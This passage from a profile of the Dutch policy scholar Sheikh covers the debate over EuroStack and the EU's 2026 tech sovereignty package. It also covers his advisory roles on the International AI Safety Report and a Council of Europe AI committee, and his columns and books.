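Other critics see EuroStack as protectionist. ECIPE's *EuroStack's Hypocrisy* argues that strict "Buy European" rules would cut companies off from leading cloud and cybersecurity services. It cites a possible loss of €610 billion a year, nearly 4 per cent of the EU economy. That estimate comes from ECIPE's research on broad restrictions on buying digital technology, so it applies to a strict version of the policy. In an interview for Plantera, *EuroStack is Europe's bid for digital strategic autonomy*, Paul Timmers, a lead author of the EuroStack study, says that Europe can rely on itself without shutting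 others out.

Dependence also has drawbacks. *Fact from Fiction* (Fermigier, 2025) points out that in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that enforce digital rules such as the EU's. A fair estimate would have to weigh the price of European alternatives against the risk of having none. It would also need to specify how strongly governments should favour European suppliers. Sheikh's lecture lists procurement as a tool but does not address this question.

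The EU has since moved in this direction. In June 2026 it presented a "tech sovereignty" package with two proposed laws, one on cloud services and AI and one on chips. The first aims to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity by 2035 and to make the public sector less reliant on American technology, according to the Belfer Center (2026). The European Parliament and member states can still amend both. ITIF's *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) raises the protectionism objection again, arguing that Europe's main problem is weak productivity growth and that protectionism would slow the adoption of digital technology.

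The WRR returned to the subject in August 2026 with a report on the "geopolitical economy". The council wants governments to buy cloud services jointly so that European suppliers can reach the necessary scale, and warns that subsidies may achieve little if Europe does not also respond to unfair trade. IO+'s article on the report, *Free market has become geopolitical, and Europe is falling behind* (2026), doesn't mention Sheikh, so the report is better evidence of the council's position than of his.

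### Two international AI bodies

Sheikh also has two advisory roles on AI, both since January 2024 according to VU Amsterdam.

Sheikh is on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the report after an international summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in the text. Sheikh's membership therefore doesn't show that he agrees with every finding, or that he has become more worried about losing control of AI since he dismissed "sci-fi scenarios" in 2023.

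The other is with MSI-AI, an expert committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The committee's task was to draft guidance on how generative AI affects freedom of expression. This subject is closer to the concerns of *Opgave AI*, and Sheikh told de Jong that people need to be able to tell what is real from what is not. VU lists the role only as "adviser", so it is unclear how much of the committee's text, if any, Sheikh wrote.

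### Columns, boards and books

Sheikh has been a columnist for the newspaper *NRC* since May 2016, more than two years before joining the WRR, and has also written regularly for the financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Sheikh's board and advisory posts outside AI policy include roles at the internet fund SIDN, the Atlantic Commission, the Netherlands Philharmonic Orchestra and the foundation behind the Dutch Month of Philosophy.

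The Digital Society Conference listed *Atlas of the Digital World* among Sheikh's books in November 2025. A biography from that June doesn't mention it, so the book may have been new in November.

That earlier biography, in Science & Cocktails' *Rivaling World Powers and Democracy* (2025), does include *Hydropolitics*, a 2019 book in Dutch about cooperation and conflict on seven seas. In 2024, the WRR also named the seas as an arena of power, alongside the poles and space, in its report on the fragmenting world order.
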